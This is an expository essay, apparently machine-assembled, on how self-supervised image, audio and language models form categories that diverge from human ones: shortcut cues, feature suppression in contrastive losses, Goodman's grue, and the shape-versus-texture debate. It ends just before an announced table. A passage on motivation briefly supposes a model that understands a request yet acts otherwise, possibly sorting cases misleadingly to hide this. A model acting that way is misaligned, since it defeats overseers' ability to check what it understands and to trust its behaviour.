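# How the Categories of Self-Supervised Models Differ from Human Ones, and What That Does to Specification

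## Categories, self-supervised learning and specification

An image model trained without labels may treat two photographs of fish as similar because each shows a person holding the fish, whereas a person sorting the photographs would call them pictures of fish. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found this pattern in several widely used models, whose similarity scores hardly depended on the fish.

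This is a case of category divergence, a systematic difference between a model's category and the human category with the same name. Such differences matter because people use human categories to instruct models, which apply their own categories instead.

### Learning without labels

In supervised learning, a person labels every training example with the right answer, such as "trout" for a photograph of a trout. Self-supervised learning takes its answers from the data itself. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes a family of methods that withhold or corrupt part of an input and train the model to predict it from the rest. Most large models of text and images now begin with this kind of training, which takes three common forms.

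GPT-type language models learn by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model assigns each token a probability based on all the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …. Training raises this probability for the texts in the training set, and nobody has to label what the texts are about.

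Masked prediction hides pieces from anywhere in the input and leaves the context on both sides. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about the Milky Way in which the language model BERT has to fill in the word "spiral" before "galaxy". In images the hidden pieces are square patches, and one well-known method has to hide about 75% of the picture. A single pixel carries much less meaning than a word, so a model can fill a small gap in a photograph just by continuing the colours around it.

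The remaining form is matching. Software makes two versions of one image by cropping, rotating or recolouring it at random, and the model is trained to give both versions similar outputs. Contrastive methods also train it to give different images outputs that are far apart. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey, also describes methods that skip this comparison and use other ways to keep the model from giving every image the same output. Matching works across media too. OpenAI's CLIP, an influential model, learned to pair photographs with their captions. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) calls caption training "weakly supervised", while the *Machine Learning* review classes it as self-supervised because the captions came with the pictures. Current image models often combine the forms, as *Sapiens2* (2026) does with masked patches and matched views.

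### Representations, distances and small classifiers

After this training, most users keep the encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called its representation or embedding. Meta's largest DINOv3 model represents an image with 4,096 numbers. The usual measure of closeness between two such vectors z₁ and z₂ is cosine similarity, (z₁ · z₂) / (|z₁| |z₂|), which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The model treats inputs with nearby vectors as alike. Most of the trouble arises because the formula doesn't show in what respect they are alike.

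An algorithm can sort embeddings into clusters of near neighbours, again without any names. Siméoni and colleagues chose much of their training data this way. They took about 17 billion Instagram images and clustered their embeddings from an earlier model, DINOv2, at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones. They then sampled evenly across the hierarchy to get 1.7 billion images. Which images had similar DINOv2 embeddings therefore affected which ones its successor was trained on.

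Users usually want something narrower than similarity, such as a diagnosis. A task like this that reuses a pretrained representation is called a downstream task. To do it with little compute, one can freeze the encoder and fit a small classifier to its embeddings using labelled examples. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes such a classifier for chest X-rays, with about 2.1 million trainable parameters on top of a frozen model of nearly 7 billion.

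The simplest version is a linear classifier, which computes a score w · z + b for each class and picks the highest. Two inputs whose embeddings lie a distance d apart can differ in any one score by at most |w| times d, so inputs with nearly identical embeddings get nearly the same scores unless the weights are very large. A classifier can reweight what the encoder recorded, but it cannot recover a difference that the encoder dropped. A flaw in one encoder can therefore turn up in many applications at once, which is the danger that Kauffmann and colleagues stress.

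### How people group things

In *Principles of Categorization*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch defined a category as "a number of objects that are considered equivalent" for the purposes of that categorization. The definition applies to machines as well as people. An embedding represents only how close inputs are to one another, and a category appears when a classifier or clustering algorithm groups some of them together, or when a system responds to them in the same way.

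An old view in philosophy and psychology held that a category is defined by a list of criteria, and that everything meeting them is equally a member. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested this on six everyday categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles. They took 20 members of each, which earlier subjects had rated for how well they fitted their idea of the category, and asked 400 students to list the attributes of individual items. They found no such lists of criteria. Four of the categories had only one attribute that was true of all 20 members, and the other two had none. Some of the shared attributes were also useless as criteria, such as "you eat it" for fruit, which is true of many other things. Overlapping attributes held each category together, and most members shared some attributes with many others.

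Rosch and Mervis then scored each attribute by the number of members that had it, and added up the scores of each item's attributes. Items with high totals were generally the ones people had rated as good examples. Chair came first among the furniture and telephone last. This pattern is called typicality, or graded membership, and the clearest cases are called prototypes.

Typicality effects are robust. Rosch reports that people agree closely on which members of a category are good examples, even where they disagree about its boundary. People also confirm faster that a typical member belongs, and children learn typical members earlier. In ordinary speech, people say a penguin is "technically" a bird but don't say that of a robin. Rosch concluded that these findings rule out some accounts of how the mind stores categories but fit several others, including accounts in which it stores a summary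 of the category and accounts in which it stores remembered examples.

Human categories also have a preferred level of detail. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) had 200 students list attributes for 90 names in nine hierarchies such as furniture, chair, kitchen chair. Students listed very few attributes for "furniture", many more for "chair", and few additional ones for "kitchen chair". The middle level was also the broadest at which objects have similar outlines and people use them with similar body movements. Rosch and colleagues called it the basic level and explained it through cue validity, which is how often a cue such as "has a seat" occurs with the category relative to how often it occurs overall. Basic categories have many cues that are common among their members and rare elsewhere.

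Anthropologists' work on folk classification had suggested that the basic level for plants and animals would be that of "oak" or "maple", but for the students it was that of "tree". The proposed explanation was that the students knew too little about trees. People's categories depend on what they know, so anyone comparing human categories with a model's has to specify which people they mean.

### Four kinds of divergence

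In the mildest-looking divergence, both sides pick out the same members by different cues. A customer in a hardware shop may recognize the staff by their red aprons, while the manager knows them by the payroll. They will agree on who works there until another customer walks in wearing a red apron. The classic real case is Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to rely on subtle facial expressions of the people asking, and could not answer when he could not see a face.

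If the questioner's face always reveals the answer, a horse that understands the questions and a horse that watches faces will get the same score, however many questions are asked. The same is true of any model test in which the two cues always occur together. Only inputs that separate the cues, such as a questioner behind a screen or a fish without the angler, can show which one is being used. When such inputs turn up in ordinary use, a model's category that seemed to match the human one fully turns out to have different members.

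The cue a learner picks up depends partly on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught the same invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a small image network. When only one of the six lessons was labelled and the pictures were closely matched, the children scored 100% on categories defined by shape and 69% on those defined by size. The network scored 53% on shape, close to guessing, and 91% on size. The experiment shows that identical teaching can favour different cues in different learners, though a network trained on a handful of pictures is weak evidence about large pretrained models.

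Category boundaries can also differ. A host who asks for vegetarian dishes and a guest who counts fish as vegetarian will agree that lentil soup qualifies but disagree about salmon. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) cite the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. In their interpretation, the system lacked the concept of crossing a street anywhere else, so its category "pedestrian" was narrower than the human one. Tests reveal a boundary difference only if they include cases that one category covers and the other doesn't.

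Two parties may also agree on every member of a category but differ on which members are typical. Someone who is asked to bring fruit and brings olives has technically done what was asked, but Rosch and Mervis's list of twenty fruits ranks orange first and olive last. Yes-or-no questions about membership cannot reveal this difference. Finding it requires asking the parties to rank members by typicality or to produce an example.

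Finally, one side may have a category that the other lacks. Rosch remarks that a dog's perceived world must include attributes of smell that people cannot detect, and dogs presumably make distinctions among smells that people have no words for. A model may also lack a category that people have, as young children lack the concept of volume. They believe that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour equal amounts, and Rane, Bruna and colleagues point out how hard this makes it to agree on a fair division of juice. Categories that only the model has are the hardest to look for, because people write their tests in their own vocabulary.

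### Why every specification leans on the receiver

A specification is anything people use to tell a system what they want. It may be an instruction, a set of training examples, or a reward. The reward now often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score outputs. Every specification is finite but has to cover situations its makers never listed. The system extends it to new situations that it treats as similar to the ones the specification covers explicitly.

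The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this point about words with an imaginary linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the linguist can observe fits all three. People seldom have this problem with one another because they already divide the scene into much the same categories. Labelled examples are ambiguous in the same way, since ten photographs labelled "fish" may also fit the category "wet things". So are human ratings when a reward model scores an output unlike any that people rated, because the ratings fit more than one way of scoring it.

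In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues consider a case where the specification is a person's behaviour. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's values from their actions. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. She could reach the bakery, which is in a courtyard, through an unlocked building, but she does not know it is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the fast-food place. An observer who assumes that Alice divides buildings into locked and unlocked, as the observer does, will conclude that she likes fast food.

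In simulated mazes with the same structure, the simulated walker reached the preferred goal in only one of three demonstrations, because the others required a shortcut that the walker took for a wall. The standard method concluded, confidently and wrongly, that the other goal was worth more. A version that also inferred how the walker understood the maze got the preference right, and the judgments of 100 human participants were much closer to this version. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues also derived a ceiling on the damage:

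performance gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between the true effects of actions and the effects the person assumes)

Here R_max is the largest reward and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so in tasks with a long horizon even a small conceptual mismatch leaves room for a large loss. In this experiment the machine misread the person even though its concept was richer than hers.

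### Error, ambiguity and motivation

A wrong answer reflects a category divergence only if it recurs under a condition that can be stated in advance, such as "whenever a person is in the frame", and persists when the input is clearer. If a model mislabels a blurred trout but would label a sharper picture of the same scene correctly, it has made an ordinary error, and such errors follow no consistent pattern.

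People disagree about ambiguous cases, such as whether a stove is furniture. A model whose answer matches that of half the people has not diverged from the human category, because there is no single boundary to diverge from. A model diverges to the extent that it differs from people by more, or in a different direction, than they differ from each other. Since people agree more on typicality than on boundaries, a model can be within the range of human opinion on whether a stove is furniture and still be far outside it on which furniture is typical.

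Distinguishing a divergence in categories from a failure of motivation has the largest practical consequences. A model may represent exactly what a request means and do something else because its training rewarded something else. Similarly, a clerk who understands "file the complaints by date" but throws them away understands the category "complaint". The two failures can look identical from outside. One partial check is to have the system sort cases when the result has no consequences. If it sorts them as people do but then acts otherwise, the fault is probably in its motivation, though a model disposed to mislead could also sort misleadingly. The two failures also need different remedies. Stronger rewards for compliance do little to fix a category divergence when the system already complies with the request as its own categories define it, and a shared vocabulary would not stop the clerk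 from throwing complaints away.

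## Why training without labels produces its own categories

Data alone do not contain one correct grouping. To sort anything, a learner has to give some properties more weight than others, and in self-supervised learning the training objective largely determines which ones. A model trained on many photographs therefore may not group them as people do, into categories such as dogs, chairs and fish.

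### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that unless some properties count more than others, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. He counted the properties that two objects share. If we treat each possible property of n objects as the set of objects that have it, there are 2ⁿ properties, because each object can be in or out of a set. The properties that two objects share are the sets that contain both. Each of the other n − 2 objects can still be in or out, so any two objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

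With one duckling and two swans there are eight predicates, and every pair shares two of them. The swans share "is a bird" and "is white". The duckling and the first swan share "is a bird" and some predicate true of only those two, such as "hatched on this side of the pond". Most people would count whiteness and ignore the side of the pond, but doing so weights the predicates, which the theorem shows is unavoidable. Leaving the silly predicates off the list doesn't avoid the weighting, because someone has to decide which ones are silly.

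No single way of weighting features suits every purpose. The psychologists Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner pointed out that a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes are given enough weight.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about predictions. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald examined after that date should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

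Grue's definition has to mention a date only if one starts with the words "green" and "blue", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. "Bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and otherwise green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen". The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no rule about the form of a definition, such as a ban on dates, can favour green over grue.

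Goodman's answer was entrenchment. People have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", and when two hypotheses have the same record, people choose the one with the better entrenched predicate. This describes how people choose but doesn't explain why their choices work. Another answer appeals to natural kinds, groupings that exist in the world and that successful creatures learn to track. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a version in which predicates become entrenched because evolution shaped human perception to respond to some properties and not others.

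An image encoder trained only on pixels has neither source of guidance. A language model picks up some entrenched predicates because people wrote the text it learns from. But both kinds of model also get a weighting from their training objective, which may not match the human one. Shortcuts are the practical counterpart of grue because they fit the training data as well as the intended cue does, and the difference appears only later.

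### Contrastive learning and the InfoNCE loss

Contrastive learning makes its weighting fairly explicit. Given one view of an image, the encoder has to pick out the matching view from a batch. The standard measure of failure is the InfoNCE loss:

loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the two matching views, and each sᵢ is the similarity to a view of another image, called a negative. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The fraction in the brackets is the probability the encoder gives the right match.

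The formula contains no categories such as "dog" or "chair". What may vary within a category depends on the random edits, called augmentations, that produce the two views. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual aim as preserving "content" while changing "style", but the designer chooses which features count as content and which as style. If the software recolours images at random, a red apple and its green copy have to match, so the encoder learns to disregard colour. This helps it recognize apples but makes it worse at judging whether they are ripe. Cropping can also have side effects, since one crop of a photograph may show a dog and another only the lawn behind it, and training makes the encoder represent the two more similarly.

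The loss also determines when learning stops. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a batch offers 256 candidates, the matching view and 255 negatives. An encoder that finds them all equally similar gives the right one a probability of 1/256, and its loss is ln 256, or 5.55. Now suppose the encoder gives the match a similarity of 1 and every negative a similarity of 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(0) is 1, the loss becomes

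−ln [ 22,026 / (22,026 + 255) ] ≈ 0.01.

Almost no further gain is possible. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) derives the gradient and shows that the pull on the matching view is proportional to one minus the probability of the right match. In this example, that quantity falls from 0.996 to 0.011, so the pull becomes about 87 times weaker.

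If every photograph in the batch has its own overall tint, and the augmentations don't change it, an encoder can reach a loss of 0.01 by recording only the tint, without recognizing any objects. Learning to tell dogs from chairs could then lower the loss by at most another 0.01.

With only 16 tints, each shared by 16 photographs, tint can't distinguish an image from the 15 others that have the same one. Tint alone can then lower the loss only to about ln 16, or 2.77, half its starting value, and the model has to use other properties to lower it further. The more finely a cue divides the batch, the less the model has to learn from other properties.

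### Feature suppression

Researchers call this crowding out "feature suppression". Chen, Luo and Li (2020) produced it deliberately in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* by adding competing cues to images. They trained an encoder with SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, then fitted linear classifiers to find out what it had learned.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network without labels on images of two handwritten digits and enlarged one of the digits. When both were 20 pixels wide, a classifier could identify either from the network's embedding about 99% of the time. When one was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on it stayed at 99%, but accuracy on the small digit fell to 20%, close to the 17% from an untrained network. A network trained with labels still identified the small digit 99% of the time, so the digit was still learnable. In another experiment, the researchers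 pasted digits over photographs. As they used more distinct digits, the encoder captured the digits better and the objects in the photographs worse.

The most extreme test gave each image extra channels that held a random number, identical in both views and unchanged by the augmentations. On a set of small colour photographs, a random number of fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the picture altogether. Larger batches did not solve the problem, because each additional bit doubles the batch size needed. At 30 bits, a batch would need more than a billion images.

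More training would not necessarily fix these encoders. Robinson and colleagues proved that, in an idealized case with unlimited negatives and evenly distributed features, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it keeps or discards any given feature. They then trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss made fewer errors about colour but more about shape and texture, so a lower loss can come with a worse representation for a given task.

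Robinson and colleagues also found that the choice of negatives affects which features the encoder suppresses. If every image in a comparison is red, colour can't identify the match, so the encoder has to use another feature. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect because it gives more weight to the negatives that the encoder separates least well from the image being matched. In their experiments, this made the encoder represent shape and texture better but colour worse. To avoid this trade-off, they altered the embeddings during training to remove the features the encoder was relying on, and trained it on both the altered and original versions, which reduced suppression.

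How serious suppression is depends on how it is defined. Robinson and colleagues define a suppressed feature as one whose value has no effect on the distribution of embeddings. Wu and colleagues call a feature suppressed if no weighted sum of the embedding's numbers reproduces it exactly. This definition is weaker because the embedding may still contain the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. The practical result is much the same for people who freeze an encoder and fit only a linear classifier.

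Wu and colleagues propose a different loss that increases the spread between images relative to the spread between views of one image. They used it to train an encoder on unlabelled pictures of white blood cells, then fine-tuned the encoder to diagnose a rare leukaemia. It did better than the self-supervised alternatives, but the final test had only 24 patients, so the result is weak evidence that the method works more widely.

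Suppression also occurs without artificial cues. *CytoNet* (2025) found that the brain tissue images SimCLR placed nearest to one another shared blood vessels and tissue form but often came from different brain areas.

### Mentioning a property is not enough

Adding training data to help a model recognize a property it neglects can make it worse at recognizing another. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) reports this for a model that matches sound clips to captions. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the model's accuracy at recognizing spoken keywords from 13% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy at recognizing emotion in a voice from 35% to 21%.

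Tonmoy then trained the model further on 29,428 clips whose captions all mentioned an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter. Its accuracy on emotion did not change. Training on a smaller set of 7,442 clips raised emotion accuracy to 51% but lowered keyword accuracy by five points. In the small set, actors spoke the same twelve sentences in different emotional tones, so tone was often the only thing that distinguished one caption from another. In the large set, a typical caption described a man yelling with ducks in the background, and the model could match the clip to its caption using the ducks alone.

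The two sets also contained different recordings, which might have explained the result, so Tonmoy kept the audio of the large set and replaced its varied captions with a few that differed only in emotion. This raised accuracy on emotion by nine points. A contrastive model learns a property when it needs that property to match recordings to captions, and naming the property in every caption does not create that need.

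Radiology shows the opposite difficulty, in which learning the right categories doesn't lower the loss enough. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that match chest X-rays to the reports written about them. Many reports make the same few statements, such as that the heart is enlarged or the lungs are clear. If m reports in a batch are true of an X-ray, a model that has learned only the medical findings can do no better than give each a probability of 1/m, so its loss cannot fall below ln m, which is again 2.77 for 16 such reports.

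The training target still treats one report as right and the others as wrong. To get the loss below ln m, the model has to use cues that identify the individual pair, such as a turn of phrase in the report or a marker on the film. Gao and colleagues observed the effect on diagnostic accuracy, which rose, peaked and then declined while the loss kept falling. The model's accuracy at locating an enlarged heart fell from 39% at the peak to 21% at the end of training.

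To check whether the effect was specific to medicine, they built an artificial version out of cubes, spheres and cylinders with a few possible colours, sizes and materials. Accuracy rose and fell in the same way, peaking at about the loss they had calculated in advance. Their remedy, counting every report that is true of an X-ray as a match, largely removed the decline. But it requires a program that extracts the findings from each report, and that program reintroduces a human category.

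Gao and colleagues argue that ordinary web captions mostly avoid this problem because few captions fit more than one image. But longer captions allow a different shortcut. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes models that rely on a long caption's opening summary sentence, and proposes dropping that sentence from some training examples.

### Masked prediction

The standard masked-prediction model for images is the masked autoencoder. Its loss is the average squared difference between the true and predicted pixels of the hidden patches. Unlike the contrastive loss, it still provides a training signal once the encoder can tell images apart, because identifying an image is not enough to predict its hidden pixels.

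*Zero-Flow Encoders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this matters by covering the top left corner of every training image with a random patch unique to that image. SimCLR's accuracy on a set of photographs with ten classes fell from 70% to 10%, no better than guessing. A masked autoencoder stayed at about 56%, since the patch contains no information about the rest of the picture. Without the patches, SimCLR was clearly the better of the two. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar contrast with their random numbers, which hardly affected a model trained to reconstruct its input.

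Reconstruction gives local detail more weight than a person sorting photographs would. Every pixel counts equally, so a large lawn contributes more to the loss than a small dog on it, and nearby colours and textures predict much of the lawn. In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) tested a masked autoencoder throughout training on ordinary photographs and on versions with altered textures. Accuracy kept improving on the ordinary photographs but peaked partway through training on the altered ones and then declined. They attribute the decline to a growing reliance on texture.

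Training on altered images was not enough to solve the problem. When the model had to reconstruct an altered image from visible pieces of that same image, it learned to copy the new texture. Fu and colleagues conclude that training should vary the unwanted property in the input but keep it out of the target. This gives masked prediction a counterpart to augmentation, and again a person has to specify the unwanted property first.

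Comparisons between objectives are often hard to interpret because the models differ in other ways. For example, Wang and colleagues used a transformer for the masked autoencoder and a small convolutional network for SimCLR. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept architecture, size and data fixed and varied only the balance between predicting an image's label and modelling the image itself. On all six comparisons with human vision, including judgments of similarity and gloss, the most human-like model combined the two objectives. The study doesn't rank self-supervised methods, because label prediction requires labels, but it shows that the objective alone can change which images a network treats as alike.

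### Next-token prediction

In language models, the weighting comes from the contexts in which words occur. A model of this kind computes a vector h from the text so far and stores a vector u for each word that might come next. The product u · h gives the word's score, and the scores determine the probabilities. For any two words, such as "hot" and "cold", it follows that

ln [ p(hot) / p(cold) ] = (u_hot − u_cold) · h.

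After "The water in the pool was", the two words are about equally likely, so the left side is close to zero and the difference between the two word vectors must have almost no effect. After "The kettle has just boiled, so the water is", "hot" might be 20 times as likely, and the difference has to produce ln 20, or about 3. Most sentences that can contain one word can also contain the other, so training tends to keep their vectors close together, with a difference that shows up only in some contexts.

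Antonyms are the standard example of this effect. To a person, "hot" and "cold" are opposites, but they occur with the same nouns, in the same positions and in texts on the same subjects. Judged by context alone, "hot" may be closer to "cold" than to "scalding", which appears in fewer kinds of sentences.

The representation of a whole passage is less prone to this confusion, because it has to support predictions about what follows. People reheat cold soup and blow on hot soup, so a model that predicts the next sentence well must distinguish the two. But the model may lose distinctions that seldom affect the following text. A leaflet that recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and one that recommends 50 may continue in the same words, and learning to predict those words doesn't require the model to distinguish the doses. It may still distinguish them because some other text depends on the difference.

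### Simplicity bias and its limits

When two cues lower the loss equally, the loss cannot explain why a network learns one and not the other. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features even when more complex ones predict just as well.

Robinson and colleagues measure how simple a feature is by how well a linear classifier can read it from the network before any training. This keeps the explanation from being circular, as it would be if "simple" meant only "whatever the network learned". Colour scores high on this measure, and their encoders learned colour when matching was easy. The digit experiment fits too, because the large digit was easier to read before training. A classifier using the untrained network read the 80-pixel digit correctly 29% of the time, against 17% for the small one.

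What counts as simple still depends on the learner. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) cites Goodman's point that simplicity is relative to a language: for someone who has the word "grue", "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green". For a network, simplicity is relative to its architecture and the format of its input. Chen and colleagues wrote their random numbers as separate on-off channels to make them easy to learn. The same information written as a single number might have interfered less with learning from the picture. In Qiu and Leong's experiment, size was easier than shape for the network but harder for the children.

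Simplicity alone also doesn't determine which property a network learns. Robinson and colleagues reversed the preference for colour by changing the temperature, with the same architecture and images. Tonmoy restored the recognition of emotion by changing what the captions had in common. In both cases the network was able to learn the neglected property, which became useful once the easier cue no longer solved the task.

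Models can also come to rely more on shortcuts late in training. Gao and colleagues' X-ray model learned the findings first and drifted towards markers and devices afterwards, and Fu and colleagues' masked autoencoder became more dependent on texture late in training. If networks simply learned the easiest cues first, shortcuts should instead dominate early and give way to better features later. The remaining loss explains these cases better than simplicity does, because once the model has learned the useful features, only the unwanted cues can lower the loss further. Stopping earlier would help, but the training loss doesn't show when to stop. Both groups could locate the peak only because they had a separate test for the category they wanted.

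## Texture bias and the dispute over how to measure it

The masked autoencoder that drifted towards texture late in training is an example of the best-studied mismatch between image models and people. Since 2018, many researchers have held that networks recognize objects mainly by texture, while people recognize them mainly by shape. That claim rests largely on one test, and recent work has found flaws in the test serious enough to change the claim.

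### Shape, texture and texture bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines an object's shape as all the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including contours inside the outline that a silhouette leaves out, such as the edge of a car door. A region of an image is a texture if its statistics are the same throughout, so that any patch looks much like any other. By this definition, fur is a texture, and so is a photograph crammed with bottles, even though each bottle has its own shape.

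Shape and texture are hard to separate, as with the bottles, because what counts as shape up close can count as texture from further away. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes global shape, the outline of the whole object, from local shape, the form of its parts. Much of the dispute is about whether networks that seemed to use texture were really using local shape.

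A model has a texture bias if it usually goes by texture when an image's shape belongs to one class and its texture to another. The standard measure is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

and a score below 50% counts as a texture bias. Answers that name neither class drop out. For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested ResNet-50, a widely used image network. It named the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. The other 40% of its answers matched neither.

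### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with four convolutional networks (CNNs), which build up their features by passing small filters over the image. All four were trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. Either a need for texture or unfamiliarity with such images could explain this, since the networks had learned only from photographs. The researchers therefore wanted fairly natural-looking images in which shape and texture conflicted.

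They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, clock and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. They used only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They then combined the photographs with the textures by style transfer, in which an algorithm changes one picture until its local statistics match those of another, while its layout stays roughly the same. For example, a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin became a cat with elephant skin. The full set had 1,280 images.

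Each participant saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The noise limited further processing in the brain, which made the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said that no answer was right or wrong.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17% and 43% of the time. These networks date from 2012 to 2015 and learned from labels, so the figures apply to an earlier generation of models.

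Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the texture bias came from the training data. A modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still included the right ImageNet class in its top five guesses 70% of the time, so a network can do well on ImageNet without taking in a whole object. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. When trained and tested on these images, the patch network scored only 10%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79%. This training also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

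### What makes a network favour texture

Hermann and colleagues tested whether texture is easier than shape for CNNs to learn by training networks on large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The large letter represents shape and the small one texture, and neither is harder to identify in principle. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Shape can still be difficult to learn from very few examples, as it was for the small network in Qiu and Leong's experiment.

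Augmentation had the biggest influence on shape bias in networks trained on ImageNet. Training usually uses random crops, some as small as 8% of the picture, which often cut off an object's outline but keep its texture. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Milder random crops combined with colour distortion, blur and noise raised it to 48.7%, and stronger augmentation with longer training raised it to 62.2%. As shape bias rose, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

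They also tested self-supervised versions of ResNet-50. They froze the convolutional layers, trained new final layers on labelled ImageNet photographs and ran the cue-conflict test. SimCLR scored 37.0%, against 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. But a supervised network trained with SimCLR's augmentations scored 40.4%, so the augmentations probably explain the difference better than the absence of labels does. A network trained to detect how far an image was rotated scored 32.3%, and an early matching method that used crops and greyscale conversion scored 14.4%. Architecture mattered less. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation that transformers use, lowered the score from 23.2% to 20.2%.

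A network can encode more than its answers reveal. Hermann and colleagues froze two texture-biased networks and trained linear classifiers to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from their internal layers. Using AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers identified shape 78% of the time and texture 66% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Using ResNet-50, they identified shape 66% of the time and texture 81% of the time. Shape became harder to read in the layers nearest the output. Both networks had encoded shape but given it little weight, so someone who reuses a frozen encoder may be able to train a shape-based classifier on it by choosing examples that require using shape.

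How much a network relies on texture also depends on which classes it has to tell apart. Dai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, trained networks to recognize pigs either among cats, dogs and lions or among hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions. Smoothing away the pigs' texture hurt recognition more in the second group, where only the pig is hairy. A measurement of a network's texture bias therefore partly reflects the choice of classes in the test.

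### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert and colleagues argue that the experiment pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer covers the whole picture, so an airplane with the texture of clocks also has a background full of clocks. A CNN adds up evidence from all over the image, and there is far more evidence for "clock" than for "airplane". The textures also carry colour and pieces of shape, such as the parts of chairs still visible in a boat with the texture of chairs. The people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have led anyone in doubt to go by shape.

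Many of the images are also hard to recognize. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. People who cannot tell what a texture represents have little choice but to answer with the shape, so part of the 95.9% may come from poor textures.

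### Removing one cue at a time

Instead of putting cues in conflict, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue, left the others as intact as possible and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, disrupted local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey.

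Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of the same 800 photographs. The people chose from written names instead of icons and could answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

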